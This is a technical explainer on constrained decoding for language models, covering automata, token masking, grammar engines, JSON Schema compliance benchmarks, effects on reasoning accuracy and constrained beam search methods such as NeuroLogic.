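The running example needs the three-state ordering automaton, a two-state automaton for the ban on "cat", and an eight-state automaton that counts from zero to six words and has one more state for longer texts. Their product has 3 × 2 × 8 = 48 states. Many of these can be merged, because a text with "cat" or a seventh word fails whatever else it contains.

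That leaves 21 combinations of progress and words written. Three of these cannot occur, since writing "dog" takes at least one word and writing "dog" then "ball" takes at least two. The other 18 appear below, each with its distance to acceptance, which is the fewest further words needed to reach an accepting state.

| Progress | 0 words | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No "dog" yet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | dead | dead |
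| "Dog", no later "ball" | – | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | dead |
| "Dog" then "ball" | – | – | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The only accepting state is at the bottom right. "The dog chased a red ball" moves along the top row for one word, drops to the middle row at "dog", and drops to the bottom row at "ball", its sixth word. "A red ball hit the" stays in the top row because "ball" doesn't count until "dog" has appeared, and its fifth word takes it into a dead state.

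Fifteen of the 18 combinations can still succeed. The three that can't can merge with every state reached after "cat" or a seventh word, so the whole rule compiles to 16 states. This is the smallest possible automaton for the rule that has a transition for every word. *State Complexity of Pattern Matching in Regular Languages* (2018) describes the standard test, by which an automaton is minimal if every state is reachable and, for any two states, some continuation succeeds from one and fails from the other. Here, states in different columns require continuations of different lengths, and states in the same column differ in which words are still required.

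### Distance to acceptance

A program computes these distances by working backwards through the transitions from the accepting states. States it never reaches are dead, and Papay and Klinger assign them an infinite distance. In the table, the distance of a live state depends only on the column, because the rule fixes the length. Without the length rule, the distances in the three rows would be 2, 1 and 0, however many words the text already had.

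If the only length limit is a maximum, a partial text is completable when its distance is no greater than the length remaining. Collura and colleagues measure both in tokens, and their decoder discards any partial text that fails this test. In their formula requiring "cat" and "politician", "cat" and the end-of-text marker take one token each and "politician" takes three. The distance is therefore 5 at the start, 4 after "cat" alone, 2 after "politician" alone, and 1 after both. It is infinite if the text ends before both words appear.

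If the output must have an exact length, the checker needs a stricter test. Under the earlier rule that "dog" and "ball" must alternate, ending in "ball", one more word is enough after "dog", but no continuation of exactly two words works. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) therefore checks whether an accepting state can be reached in exactly the number of tokens that remain.

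Paltzer's *Regular Language Membership Constraint* describes a similar calculation from staff scheduling, where an automaton specifies which sequences of day shifts, night shifts and days off are legal. The algorithm makes one copy of the states for each position in the schedule. A forward pass marks the combinations of state and position that a sequence can reach, and a backward pass deletes those that cannot lead to a legal ending. With the three-state ordering automaton and six positions, the forward pass finds the 18 combinations in the table and the backward pass leaves 15.

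A finite distance means that a valid continuation exists, but the model may be unlikely to generate it. Some sampling methods therefore estimate the probability of reaching a valid output from each state.

### Where the number of states explodes

Sixteen states is a small number, but the count grows quickly when a rule requires the automaton to track many independent facts. If k different words must appear in any order, the automaton has to track which of them have already appeared, as Papay and Klinger point out. There are 2ᵏ possible subsets, so ten required words need 1,024 states and twenty need more than a million. These states can't be merged, because each subset leaves a different set of words to write. If the twenty words must appear in a fixed order, 21 states are enough.

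A regular expression can be much larger than an automaton for the same texts. For texts that use each of n symbols exactly once, the 2020 paper *Regular expression length via arithmetic formula complexity* gives an automaton with 2ⁿ states and cites a proof that the length of any regular expression for them grows almost as fast as 4ⁿ.

A ban on repeating any word is even more demanding, because the automaton must keep track of every word used. Paltzer draws the automaton for an alphabet of three letters, which has eight states, one for each set of letters already used. A vocabulary of 10,000 words would give 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ states, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Limiting the text to six words still leaves about 8 × 10¹⁷ possible sets of five used words. An ordinary program can enforce the rule by keeping a list of the words in the current text, without building states that the text does not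 visit. It can also decide completability easily, by checking that the text has no repeats so far and that enough unused words remain.

A short LTLf formula can cause a similar explosion in the number of states. The formula F(dog ∧ X X X X X X X X X Last) requires the tenth word from the end to be "dog". Because the text could end after any word, the automaton must track which of the last ten words were "dog", which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states.

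According to *Hybrid Compositional Reasoning for Reactive Synthesis from Finite-Horizon Specifications* (2019), translating an LTLf formula into a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states for one word, can produce an automaton exponentially larger than the formula in the worst case. A deterministic automaton can be doubly exponentially larger. In practice, however, the available tools for building deterministic automata performed better than those for nondeterministic ones.

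Real specifications are often long lists of small formulas joined by AND. *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for constructing programs from such specifications. The method handles the small formulas separately and simplifies intermediate results before combining them. In the worst case, it may still have to combine everything.

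Another approach builds states only when the text reaches them. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) uses formula progression, in which each state is the formula that the rest of the text must satisfy. With the ordering rule F(dog ∧ F ball), an unrelated word leaves the formula unchanged. Reading "dog" reduces it to F ball, and a later "ball" reduces that to true. A 50-word text visits at most 51 states, however large the full automaton would be. But progression does not show whether a state is dead, so a program must separately check whether the remaining formula can be satisfied, which is the PSPACE-complete problem that De Giacomo and Vardi describe.

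### Running a word automaton on tokens

The automaton for the six-word rule reads words, but the model writes tokens, whose boundaries can differ from word boundaries. One word can also have several tokenizations. *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (2026) gives the example of "cat", which can be written as "ca" and "t" or as "c" and "at". A single token can also span two parts of a pattern. In *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, Koo, Liu and He (2024) consider a pattern that repeats "foo" and then ends in "d", where the token "food" contains both the last repetition and the ending. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) found that 14% to 25% of word boundaries in Chinese, which has no spaces between words, fall inside a token, depending on the tokenizer.

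A simple solution is to convert each phrase into its usual tokens and look for that sequence. Zhang and colleagues do this for "snowing", which becomes two tokens. If the model generates the word from other tokens, the automaton does not detect it. The automaton then rejects some valid texts if the word is required (incompleteness) and lets the word through if it is banned (unsoundness).

Working with characters avoids this problem. *LatticeBridge* (2026) tracks phrases with Knuth-Morris-Pratt automata that read the characters of each token, so it recognizes a phrase however the tokenizer splits it. Koo and colleagues offer a general construction that uses a transducer, an automaton that also produces output, to convert tokens into characters. Feeding its output into a character automaton yields an automaton that reads tokens directly and accepts every available tokenization of a valid text.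 The transducer depends only on the model's vocabulary, so a developer can build it once and reuse it for every constraint.

For the six-word rule, the character automaton has to remember the unfinished word as well as the row and column of the table. A space or the end of the text finishes a word. With one possible tokenization of "The dog chased a red ball", the run looks like this:

| Token read | Words finished | Unfinished word | Progress |
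|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0 | the | no "dog" yet |
| " dog" | 1 | dog | no "dog" yet |
| " ch" | 2 | ch | "dog", no later "ball" |
| "ased" | 2 | chased | "dog", no later "ball" |
| " a" | 3 | a | "dog", no later "ball" |
| " red" | 4 | red | "dog", no later "ball" |
| " ball" | 5 | ball | "dog", no later "ball" |
| end of text | 6 | none | "dog" then "ball" |

The token " dog" does not yet count as the word "dog", because the next token might be "s" or "ma". The token " cat" does not yet break the ban on "cat", because it could still become "cattle". If the token after " cat" starts with a space, the banned word is complete and no continuation can satisfy the formula.

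For an unfinished word, the automaton only has to record which beginning of "dog", "ball" or "cat" the letters so far match, if any. There are ten possible beginnings, plus one case for no letters and one for anything else. Combining these 12 cases with the 15 live states gives at most 15 × 12 = 180 combinations. Some of these are dead even though the word-level state is live. "My dog chased its own" can be completed, but "My dog chased its own r" cannot, because the next word must be "ball". A program therefore has to compute dead states and distances again on the character automaton.

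A token is allowed if its characters lead to a state from which the output can still be accepted. Testing every token in every state is slow because vocabularies can exceed 200,000 tokens. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (Xu and Bouyarmane, 2026) presents a faster method for rules that require the output to be one string from a fixed list, such as "medical_billing", "medical_coding" or "medical_records". At the start, the token "medical" is allowed because its seven letters follow a path shared by all three strings. After "medical", the allowed tokens include "_bill", "_cod" and "_rec". The method finds the allowed tokens for every state using Aho-Corasick, with the model's tokens as the keywords and the listed strings as the text to search. This preparation took 67 milliseconds for a list of 100,000 strings.

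## Blocking invalid next tokens

A program that can work out which tokens keep a text completable can enforce the constraint by masking, which means setting the probability of every other token to zero before the decoding method picks one. Researchers usually call this kind of generation constrained decoding or structured generation.

### The masking loop

For a constraint compiled to an automaton, the program repeats six steps for each token:

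1. Read the automaton's current state q.
2. Find the allowed tokens, which lead from q to a live state, meaning one that is not dead. The end-of-text token counts as allowed only if q is accepting.
3. Set the probability of every other token to zero.
4. Add up the probabilities of the allowed tokens to get Z, and divide each of them by Z so that they sum to 1.
5. Pick a token from the new distribution, by greedy decoding, sampling or another method.
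6. Append the token, move the automaton to its new state, and start again unless the token ended the text.

*Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) writes the second step as V_valid(q) = {w ∈ V | δ*(q, w) ∈ Q_live}, where V is the vocabulary, Q_live is the set of live states, and δ*(q, w) is the state the automaton reaches from q after reading all the characters of w.

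Suppose each word is one token, the text so far is "The", and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.20 and "dog" 0.10. The six-word rule bans "cat". If all other invalid tokens have negligible probability, Z is 0.80, and the probability of "dog" rises to 0.10 / 0.80 = 0.125.

A program could instead draw a token, check only that token, and draw again if it is invalid. Moskal, Nori and colleagues point out in *LLGuidance* that this can take as many attempts as there are tokens in the vocabulary, and the model cannot start on the next token until the search ends. By contrast, a program can compute a whole mask on the CPU while the GPU computes the model's probabilities.

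### The six-word rule under a mask

Suppose the prompt doesn't mention the rule, and the model starts with "The old man threw". For these four words, the mask blocks only "cat" and the end-of-text token. After that, it leaves no choice:

| Text so far | Words left | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|
| The old man | 3 | any word except "cat" |
| The old man threw | 2 | "dog" |
| The old man threw dog | 1 | "ball" |
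| The old man threw dog ball | 0 | end of text |

After "threw", the model might give "dog" a probability of 0.001. Since "dog" is the only allowed word, Z is also 0.001, and dividing by Z raises the probability of "dog" to 1. The finished sentence has six words, has "ball" after "dog", and doesn't contain "cat", but it reads badly.

The mask allowed "threw" because a valid continuation existed, regardless of how improbable it was. If the prompt also states the rule, the model is more likely to mention the dog early, so the mask rarely has to force anything.

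The same thing happens in real code. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and Li, 2025) describes a model completing a call to a function that computes the rank of a matrix. The model's first choice, "matrix_rank", no longer existed in the software version in use, but the mask could block it only after the model had written "matrix_". Blocking it at that point raised the probability of the unrelated function "matrix_power" from 0.20% to 57.70%.

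### Making masks fast

Moskal and colleagues put the time available to compute one mask at 0.1 to 10 milliseconds. Checking every token from scratch at every step can easily take longer.

Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, did this work before generation instead. Their method, which they released in the software library Outlines, runs every token through the automaton from every state and stores the allowed tokens for each state in a table. During generation, it finds the allowed tokens with a single lookup, which takes an average time that does not depend on the size of the vocabulary.

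Their example uses a pattern for decimal numbers and a vocabulary of five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, the table allows every token except "A". If the first token is ".2", the table then allows only "42" and "1", because the number already has its decimal point. If the first token is "1", it still allows everything except "A".

The table needs an entry for every state, which is a problem for constraints with many states. The LLGuidance engine computes masks during generation instead. It arranges the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens with the same beginning share a branch. If the constraint requires digits, the engine rejects "a" and skips the tokens that start with it, such as "ab", "an", "and" and "ant". Moskal and colleagues report an average of about 50 microseconds per mask on a difficult set of tests.

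### Grammars need a stack

Many constraints on output meant for other programs involve JSON, a text format for exchanging data. JSON puts named values in braces and lists in square brackets, and either can contain the other to any depth. A finite automaton cannot check this nesting because it would need a different state for every combination of open brackets.

A context-free grammar can describe nested brackets. It is a set of rules that may refer to themselves, such as "a list contains values, and a value may be a list". A program that checks text against the grammar keeps a stack. It adds an entry for each opening bracket and removes the latest entry at each closing bracket. After `{"a":[1`, the latest entry is for "[", so "]" may come next and "}" may not.

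The stack complicates the precomputed table. A token such as "]}" closes two levels, and whether it is valid depends on what the stack holds. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) notes that many other pieces of text are valid or invalid at a given point whatever the stack holds. *XGrammar* (2024) describes an engine that determines in advance whether such tokens are valid and checks only the rest during generation. The engine keeps current and earlier stacks in one tree, so it can go back several tokens with little computation.

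Preparing these tables takes time. This matters for AI agents, in which a model calls other programs as tools, because each request may offer a different set of tools, each with its own input format. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reduced the preparation time in its tool-calling tests from more than 1,000 milliseconds to about 10. The engine prepares most masks only when generation reaches them and reuses parts that several grammars share. It slowed generation by at most 6% compared with an unconstrained model.

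A rule such as "at most 500 items" would normally require a separate state, with its own mask, for each possible number of items so far. Li and colleagues' engine instead stores the number in a counter and uses one shared mask for most of the range. On a large collection of real formats, this change alone cut average preparation time from 535 milliseconds to 5.

### How much of a schema an engine enforces

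Developers usually specify JSON output in JSON Schema, a language for stating which fields an object must have and what each may contain. An engine has to translate the schema into a grammar and may not support every JSON Schema feature.

Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected 9,558 schemas from real software for *JSONSchemaBench*. They had a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, generate one output for each schema they tested, then checked each output with a separate validator. The table gives the share of all schemas for which the output complied. Easy schemas have 10 to 30 fields, medium ones 30 to 100, and hard ones 100 to 500.

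| Engine | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 65% | 38% | 13% |
| Guidance | 86% | 69% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 75% | 57% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 79% | 52% | 28% |
| Outlines | 59% | 29% | 3% |
| OpenAI (own model) | 29% | 12% | 9% |

Outlines did worse than no engine at all, mainly because it often exceeded the 40-second time limit. OpenAI scored low because its interface rejected most of the schemas, but at least 92% of its outputs complied with the schemas it accepted.

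Geng and colleagues also measured speed, using a larger Llama model. On the easy schemas, generation took 15.8 milliseconds per token without constraints, 27.2 with llama.cpp, 39.8 with Outlines and 7.4 with Guidance. Guidance was fastest because it inserts text without running the model wherever the schema permits just one continuation. Three of the researchers also developed LLGuidance, the engine inside Guidance.

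A compliant output does not prove that the engine enforced the schema, since the model may have followed it anyway. Picard's *Comparing the Quality of Structured Generation Engines* therefore compares the engines' masks directly. The test feeds three engines a valid output for each of 5,047 schemas and looks for tokens that some engines allow and others block. An engine that allowed such a token then completes the output, and a validator checks the result. For example, an engine that allows a slash after "2026" in a date field may produce "2026/05/26", which is invalid because dates in JSON Schema use hyphens.

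The two established engines made opposite errors. XGrammar wrongly allowed 3.4 million tokens and wrongly blocked about 91,000, while LLGuidance wrongly allowed only 429 but wrongly blocked 1.5 million. In the terms used for monitors, XGrammar was mostly unsound and LLGuidance mostly incomplete. XGrammar often accepts schemas containing features it does not support, then does not enforce those features.

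The test found no errors in the third engine, dotjson, which is made by Picard's company, .txt. That result depends partly on the company's own judgement, because Picard first set aside 3.4 million disagreements involving dotjson as deliberate design choices. The test also cannot detect a mistake that all three engines share.

### What a user can request

Someone who runs an open model can choose the engine. Common server programs such as vLLM and SGLang include both LLGuidance and XGrammar-2, so their users can enforce regular expressions and grammars as well as schemas. Users of a commercial model can use only the options its provider offers.

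The first widely available option was JSON mode, which OpenAI and Google offered by 2024. It ensures that the output is valid JSON but not that it has particular fields. In August 2024, OpenAI added Structured Outputs, which enforces a schema the user supplies. When Geng and colleagues tested the commercial interfaces in early 2025, OpenAI's accepted 30% of the easy schemas and Google's Gemini interface accepted 8%. By May 2025, OpenAI had switched to LLGuidance, which let it support more schema features.

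JSON Schema can express only some of the rules on order, count and position discussed so far. It can limit the number of characters in a string and the number of items in a list, but it has no keyword for limiting the number of words, requiring one word to come before another, or requiring a word to appear in the third sentence.

The "pattern" keyword, which requires a string to match a regular expression, can fill many of these gaps if the engine supports it. A single regular expression for the six-word rule would be long because it has to combine the length, the order and the ban. LLGuidance's regular-expression library also supports AND and NOT, so the rule can be written as three short patterns joined by AND: six words, "dog" followed later by "ball", and NOT "cat".

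### Incomplete and incorrect outputs

Even a perfect mask can't guarantee valid output, because generation may stop before the text is complete. The loop that Moskal and colleagues print stops at a maximum number of tokens, so it can leave a JSON object unfinished, and therefore invalid, even though every token in it was allowed. To prevent this, an engine would have to compare the distance to acceptance with the number of tokens left, as Collura and colleagues' decoder does.

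A mask can also force a model to fill in a field for which it has no information. One of Moskal and colleagues' sample grammars avoids this by allowing either an address or a refusal that begins "Sorry, I can't help you".

More often, the output has a valid form but the wrong content. Li and colleagues tested XGrammar-2 on a standard set of tool-calling tasks. With the engine, every call the models produced had valid inputs, but the share of correct calls ranged from 33% for the smallest Llama model to 86% for the largest. Without it, the same two models had scored only 6% and 46%.

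In an example from *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026), a user asks for a 30-minute meeting with Leo. The model returns a valid entry that calendar software would accept. The person, date, time and topic are right, but the duration is 180 minutes.

### Checks beyond grammar

If a document lists the permitted values, a program can turn them into constraints. Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* for code that calls web services such as Slack and Google Calendar. Each service publishes a specification of its addresses, the kinds of request it accepts and the arguments for each. The researchers' program translates a specification into regular expressions, and the mask then blocks anything the specification doesn't contain.

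On 395 tasks, masking eliminated illegal addresses, request types and arguments. It raised the share of fully correct calls by an average of 209% or 143%, depending on how much of the call the prompt already contained. These relative gains start from a low baseline, since the same models got most calls wrong without a mask.

Maninger and colleagues also tried adding the relevant part of the specification to the prompt. This raised correctness by 113% when the model had to write the whole call. When the prompt already gave the address and request type, correctness fell by 3% because the models added arguments that the task didn't need. Combining both methods raised correctness by an average of 332% in the first setting and 111% in the second, but several models did worse with both methods than with neither.

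Some rules about code, such as type rules, depend on its meaning. *ChopChop* handles them by examining the set of programs that a partial text could still become. Its introductory example asks for a sum of odd integers with an even total. If the model has written "1+2", the tool works as follows:

1. It considers every way to read the last part. The "2" may be a complete number or the start of a longer one, such as 221.
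2. It builds a representation of all the expressions that could result. There are infinitely many, so the representation refers back to itself, like a recursive definition.
3. It applies functions called pruners, which the user writes. One removes expressions that contain an even number, and another removes those with an odd total.
4. It checks whether any expression remains.

After "1+2", the tool blocks "+" as the next token, because that would make 2 a complete term, and 2 is even. It allows another "2", because "1+221" is a valid answer. A finite automaton could enforce this rule, since a sum of odd numbers is even exactly when it has an even number of terms. A finite automaton is not enough for *ChopChop*'s main applications, which are enforcing type rules for a subset of the programming language TypeScript and requiring new code to be equivalent to a given program.

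### Does enforcing a format harm reasoning?

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that models reason worse when they have to answer in a fixed format. They tested five models on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), on joining the last letters of several words, and on tracking objects that people swap. On these tasks, free text usually scored highest and JSON mode lowest. JSON mode often helped on classification tasks, where the model picks from a list of labels.

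Some of the drop in accuracy clearly did not come from masking. In the last-letter task, every JSON-mode response from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not affect the answer. Without masking, the same model scored 74.7% on GSM8K when the prompt only asked for JSON and 49.3% when it also described the fields. With Structured Outputs, the newer GPT-4o mini scored lower than in free text on GSM8K (91.7% against 94.6%) but higher on the last-letter task.

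Will Kurt of .txt replied in 2024 that poor prompts and badly designed schemas had caused the decline. Geng and colleagues repeated the three tasks with Kurt's prompts and a schema that put the reasoning first. With Llama-3.1-8B, all four engines they tested matched or beat the unconstrained model on every task.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, offer a proof that masking the answer cannot hurt if everything else stays the same. Take a fixed prompt, a fixed piece of reasoning, and a correct answer Y* that the constraint allows. Masking divides the probability of each token in Y* by that step's Z, so:

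P_masked(Y*) = P(Y*) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T) ≥ P(Y*)

where T is the number of tokens in the answer. Every Z is at most 1, so the probability of the correct answer can only rise or stay the same.

The proof assumes that only one string counts as correct. Geng and colleagues describe a model that tends to write "89,000" where the format requires "89000". Suppose that after "89" the model continues with ",000" 90% of the time, "000" 6% of the time and "0000" 4% of the time. Masking the comma raises the probability of "89000" from 6% to 60%. Accuracy therefore rises tenfold if the scorer accepts only "89000", but falls from 96% to 60% if it also accepts "89,000". Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as wrong if a program cannot extract it in the required format, which is suitable when software will read the output but favours masking in the comparison.

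The proof also does not cover reasoning written under the constraint. Nguyen and colleagues state that the effect there can go either way.

In their experiments on open models with up to 32 billion parameters, masking matched or improved accuracy when the prompt and format stayed the same. Other measurements from 2026 show large losses in accuracy. Ray tested models with up to 3 billion parameters, including one that had to turn requests into calendar entries. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) measured how accurately models produced JSON records, such as orders and invoices, on the first attempt.

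| Source and task | Model | Without mask | With mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 80.1% | 81.6–83.8% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, last letters | Qwen3-8B | 69.4% | 72.4% |
| Picard, tool calls | Qwen3-14B | 78.2% | 75.3–80.2% |
| Ray, calendar entries | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 91.5% | 48.0% |
| *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON*, records | Hermes-4-405B | 92.5% | 35.0% |

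Masking alone does not easily explain Ray's calendar result. All the entries were valid even without the mask, so an ideal mask would have had almost nothing to remove. The engine may have required a particular spacing or field order that the validator did not, pushing the model away from how it would normally write the entry. Picard's figures also suggest that implementation matters, since the same model did worse than the unconstrained baseline with two engines and better with the third, although the third is the company's own.

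*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) separates the effect of requesting JSON from the effect of enforcing it. Across three models, the request changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 percentage points. Enforcement lowered it by a further 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. Geng and colleagues had found small gains for a model of the same family and size as Llama-3.1-8B. Prompts and formats therefore explain much of the original finding, but enforcement in current engines can still seriously reduce accuracy. Model size does not predict the effect well. The mask that hurt Hermes-4-405B raised a weaker model's score in the same test from 0% to 75%.

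The usual remedy is to let the model reason freely and constrain only the answer. A schema can put a reasoning field before the answer field, although the reasoning then has to fit inside a JSON string. Tam and colleagues had the model answer in ordinary language and then convert its answer to the required format, which gave nearly the same accuracy as free text for most models. A third method needs only one pass, in which the model writes freely until it produces a trigger, such as a marker that ends its reasoning, and the mask applies after that.

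Whether free reasoning before a masked answer improves accuracy can depend on the model. In Nguyen and colleagues' last-letter test, Qwen3.5-9B scored 89.9% with free reasoning followed by a masked answer, and 77% with everything inside JSON. Qwen3-8B scored 72.4% with free reasoning first and 78.4% with everything inside JSON. *Inference for Reasoning Models* recommends that developers measure their chosen model's accuracy with and without the constraint before enforcing a schema.

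## Searching for fluent text that satisfies the formula

Masking picks one token at a time, which is how it arrived at "The old man threw dog ball". "The dog chased a red ball" satisfies the same six-word rule and reads far better. To find such a sentence, a program has to compare whole texts. The task then becomes a search for the likeliest text among those that satisfy the rule:

ŷ = argmax P(y | x), over all texts y with Φ(y) true

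where x is the prompt and argmax means "the y with the highest value".

The search has to use the model's original probabilities, because rescaling after masking hides how poorly a forced word fits. Under the original probabilities, the forced "dog" makes the whole sentence a thousand times less probable, so a search that is also considering "The dog chased" can drop the bad sentence.

If each word's probability depended only on the previous word, a program could solve this problem exactly by keeping only the best partial text for each pair of last word and automaton state. (Collura and colleagues state a theorem that even this case is intractable, but their proof relies on a routing problem that is hard only if the route can't revisit a place, and texts can repeat words.) A language model's probabilities depend on everything written so far, so a discarded partial text might have led to the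 best complete one. Practical methods therefore approximate, mostly by modifying beam search.

### CommonGen and its scores

Researchers usually compare these methods on CommonGen, a dataset from 2020. In each task, the model gets a few everyday concepts, such as dog, frisbee, catch and throw, and must write one sentence that describes an ordinary scene and uses them all, in any inflected form. The dataset has 35,141 concept sets and 77,449 sentences. The sets used for testing average four concepts.

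Coverage is the average share of a task's concepts that appear in the output, after a program reduces each word to its dictionary form. It counts each constraint separately, so it can be higher than the share of sentences that satisfy every constraint. With four concepts per task, 97.7% coverage could mean that 9% of the sentences each miss one concept.

Quality scores compare the output with the dataset's sentences. BLEU-4 measures how many of the output's runs of one to four words also occur in those sentences. CIDEr also compares these runs but gives more weight to those that are rare in the dataset, so "catches the frisbee" counts more than "in front of a". SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relations that the sentences describe. None of these scores directly measures whether a sentence makes sense, so some papers add human ratings.

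### One beam for every automaton state

A program could run ordinary beam search and discard the finished texts that break the rule. But if texts that follow the rule are improbable, the beam would have to be infeasibly large to contain one, as Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016) point out in *Guided Open Vocabulary Image Captioning with Constrained Beam Search*.

They keep a separate beam for each state of the automaton. Suppose a caption must contain "chair" or "chairs", and also "desk" or "table". The automaton has four states: neither, chair only, desk only, and both. At each step, the program extends every partial text with every possible word, looks up the state that each extension reaches, and keeps the few most probable texts for each state. A text that mentions a chair but no desk is therefore compared only with other texts in the same state. The program takes its answer from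 the beam for "both", and stops when that beam holds a finished text more probable than every unfinished one. Adding words can only lower a text's probability, so no unfinished text can become more probable than the finished one.

In one test, the captioning model's training captions never included the word "zebra", and it described a photograph as a close-up of a cow. When it was required to use the words "zebra", "zoo", "enclosure" and "standing", it produced "A zebra standing in front of a zoo enclosure". In a second test, requiring the correct label for each image raised the share of captions that people judged at least as good as human ones from 11% to 22%.

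Allowing alternative words for a concept, such as "desk" or "table", adds no beams, but each additional required concept doubles the number of beams. Anderson and colleagues needed at most four concepts, so they needed at most 16 beams.

### Fewer beams

Hokamp and Liu's grid beam search (2017) avoids the doubling by keeping one beam for each number of constraints met. Post and Vilar's dynamic beam allocation (2018) uses a single beam of fixed size and, at each step, divides its places among hypotheses grouped by how many constraints they meet. Model calls account for most of the computation in all these methods. The table shows the number of calls for single-token constraints, where k is the beam width and C is the number of constraints. The last two columns assume k = 5.

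| Method | Texts compete if they have met | Model calls per step | C = 4 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One beam per state | the same constraints | k × 2ᶜ | 80 | 5,120 |
| Grid beam search | the same number of constraints | k × (C + 1) | 25 | 55 |
| Dynamic allocation | the same number, within one shared beam | k | 5 | 5 |

Dynamic allocation needs less computation because it explores fewer texts. With ten constraints and five places, it cannot hold even one text for each of the eleven groups.

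Forcing words in this way can badly damage the sentences. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model T5-Base on CommonGen, meaning that they trained it further on the task's examples. It then covered 94.0% of the concepts with no constraint on decoding. Grid beam search raised coverage to 100%, but CIDEr fell from 159.5 to 110.7 and SPICE from 31.9 to 27.8. (They print CIDEr at ten times the scale of the other papers here.)

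Repairing incomplete sentences cannot explain a drop that large. If 6% of the concepts were missing and each task has about four, at most 24% of the sentences needed a change. Even if all of those had dropped to zero, the average score would probably have fallen by about 24%, not 31%. Grid search must also have worsened many sentences that already complied.

In an example from *NeuroLogic A\*esque Decoding* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2021), grid search with GPT-2 was given the words "ball", "dog", "mouth" and "run" and wrote "A dog is run over by a ball and mouth agape". Part of the problem may be that the original method takes a fixed list of strings, without OR, so it has to use "run" even where the sentence needs "running".

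### NeuroLogic Decoding

NeuroLogic Decoding, the 2020 method for which Lu and colleagues wrote their CNF formulas, makes about as many model calls as ordinary beam search. It builds no automaton for the whole formula. Instead, it assigns each clause one of four states. The examples come from the earlier recipe formula, D(garlic) ∧ (D(steak) ∨ D(beef)) ∧ ¬D(pork):

| Clause state | Example |
|---|---|
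| Unmet, but later text can meet it | "garlic" has not appeared |
| Unmet for good | "pork" has appeared |
| Met, but later text can break it | "pork" has not appeared |
| Met for good | "steak" or "beef" has appeared |

A clause can move between states. The rule "if the recipe mentions steak, it must mention garlic", written ¬D(steak) ∨ D(garlic), starts out met but breakable. If "steak" appears, the clause becomes unmet but repairable, and it is permanently met once "garlic" appears too.

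At each step, the model scores every possible next token for each of the k texts in the beam. The program then reduces these candidates to k again:

1. **Pruning.** It discards every candidate with a clause that is unmet for good. From the remainder it keeps those that rank high enough both in probability and in the number of clauses met. Two settings, α and β, fix the cut-offs.
2. **Grouping.** It puts candidates together if they have met exactly the same clauses for good.
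3. **Selecting.** It ranks the candidates within each group by a score, then takes the best one from each group in turn until the beam is full. It visits the groups in order of their highest score.

The score adds a bonus for a required phrase in progress:

s = P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) + λ × max(|â| / |a|)

Here a is a phrase that could satisfy an unmet clause, |a| is its length, and |â| is the length of the part that the text has just matched. The program uses the phrase with the largest matched share. If "apple tree" must appear and the text reads "The boy climbs an apple", half of the phrase is matched. With λ at 0.1, the bonus is 0.05, which makes the search more likely to keep this text long enough to add "tree".

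Suppose a recipe must include garlic and steak, the beam has three places, and four candidates survive pruning. Two contain only garlic and score 0.30 and 0.25, one contains neither ingredient and scores 0.28, and one contains only steak and scores 0.05. Ranking by score alone would drop the steak candidate. Grouping the candidates by which ingredients they contain, then taking the highest-scoring one from each group, keeps the steak candidate and drops the second garlic one. Grid beam search would put the garlic and steak candidates in the same beam, because each has met one constraint.

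The number of possible groups still doubles with each clause, but the search keeps only k candidates, so the number of model calls does not grow. With many clauses, most groups have no candidate among those k.

### Coverage that stops short of 100%

These results for a fine-tuned GPT-2 on CommonGen come from Lu and colleagues' paper and the 2021 follow-up. Crowdworkers rated 100 outputs per method on a three-point scale.

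| Method | Coverage | BLEU-4 | CIDEr | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beam search | 82.2% | 24.7 | 13.4 | – |
| One beam per state | 97.6% | 20.6 | 12.9 | 2.23 |
| Grid beam search | 97.4% | 18.4 | 11.7 | 2.01 |
| Dynamic allocation | 97.5% | 18.7 | 12.4 | 2.15 |
| NeuroLogic | 97.7% | 26.7 | 14.7 | 2.50 |

The three older methods raised coverage but lowered quality, while NeuroLogic improved both. With T5-Large, it also raised coverage from 89.7% to 98.5% and CIDEr from 14.3 to 15.5. So forced words do not have to make a sentence worse, provided that the search can choose their form and keeps enough different partial texts as candidates.

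NeuroLogic also handled longer lists of constraints. For recipes that had to use all the given ingredients and no others, it raised the share of given ingredients used from 86.5% to 95.8% and cut extra ingredients from 14.3 to 0.6 per hundred given ingredients. In translation from English, a formula can require the feminine form of a noun and ban the masculine one, or the reverse. Such formulas raised the share of people given the correct gender in German from 60.5% to 91.0%.

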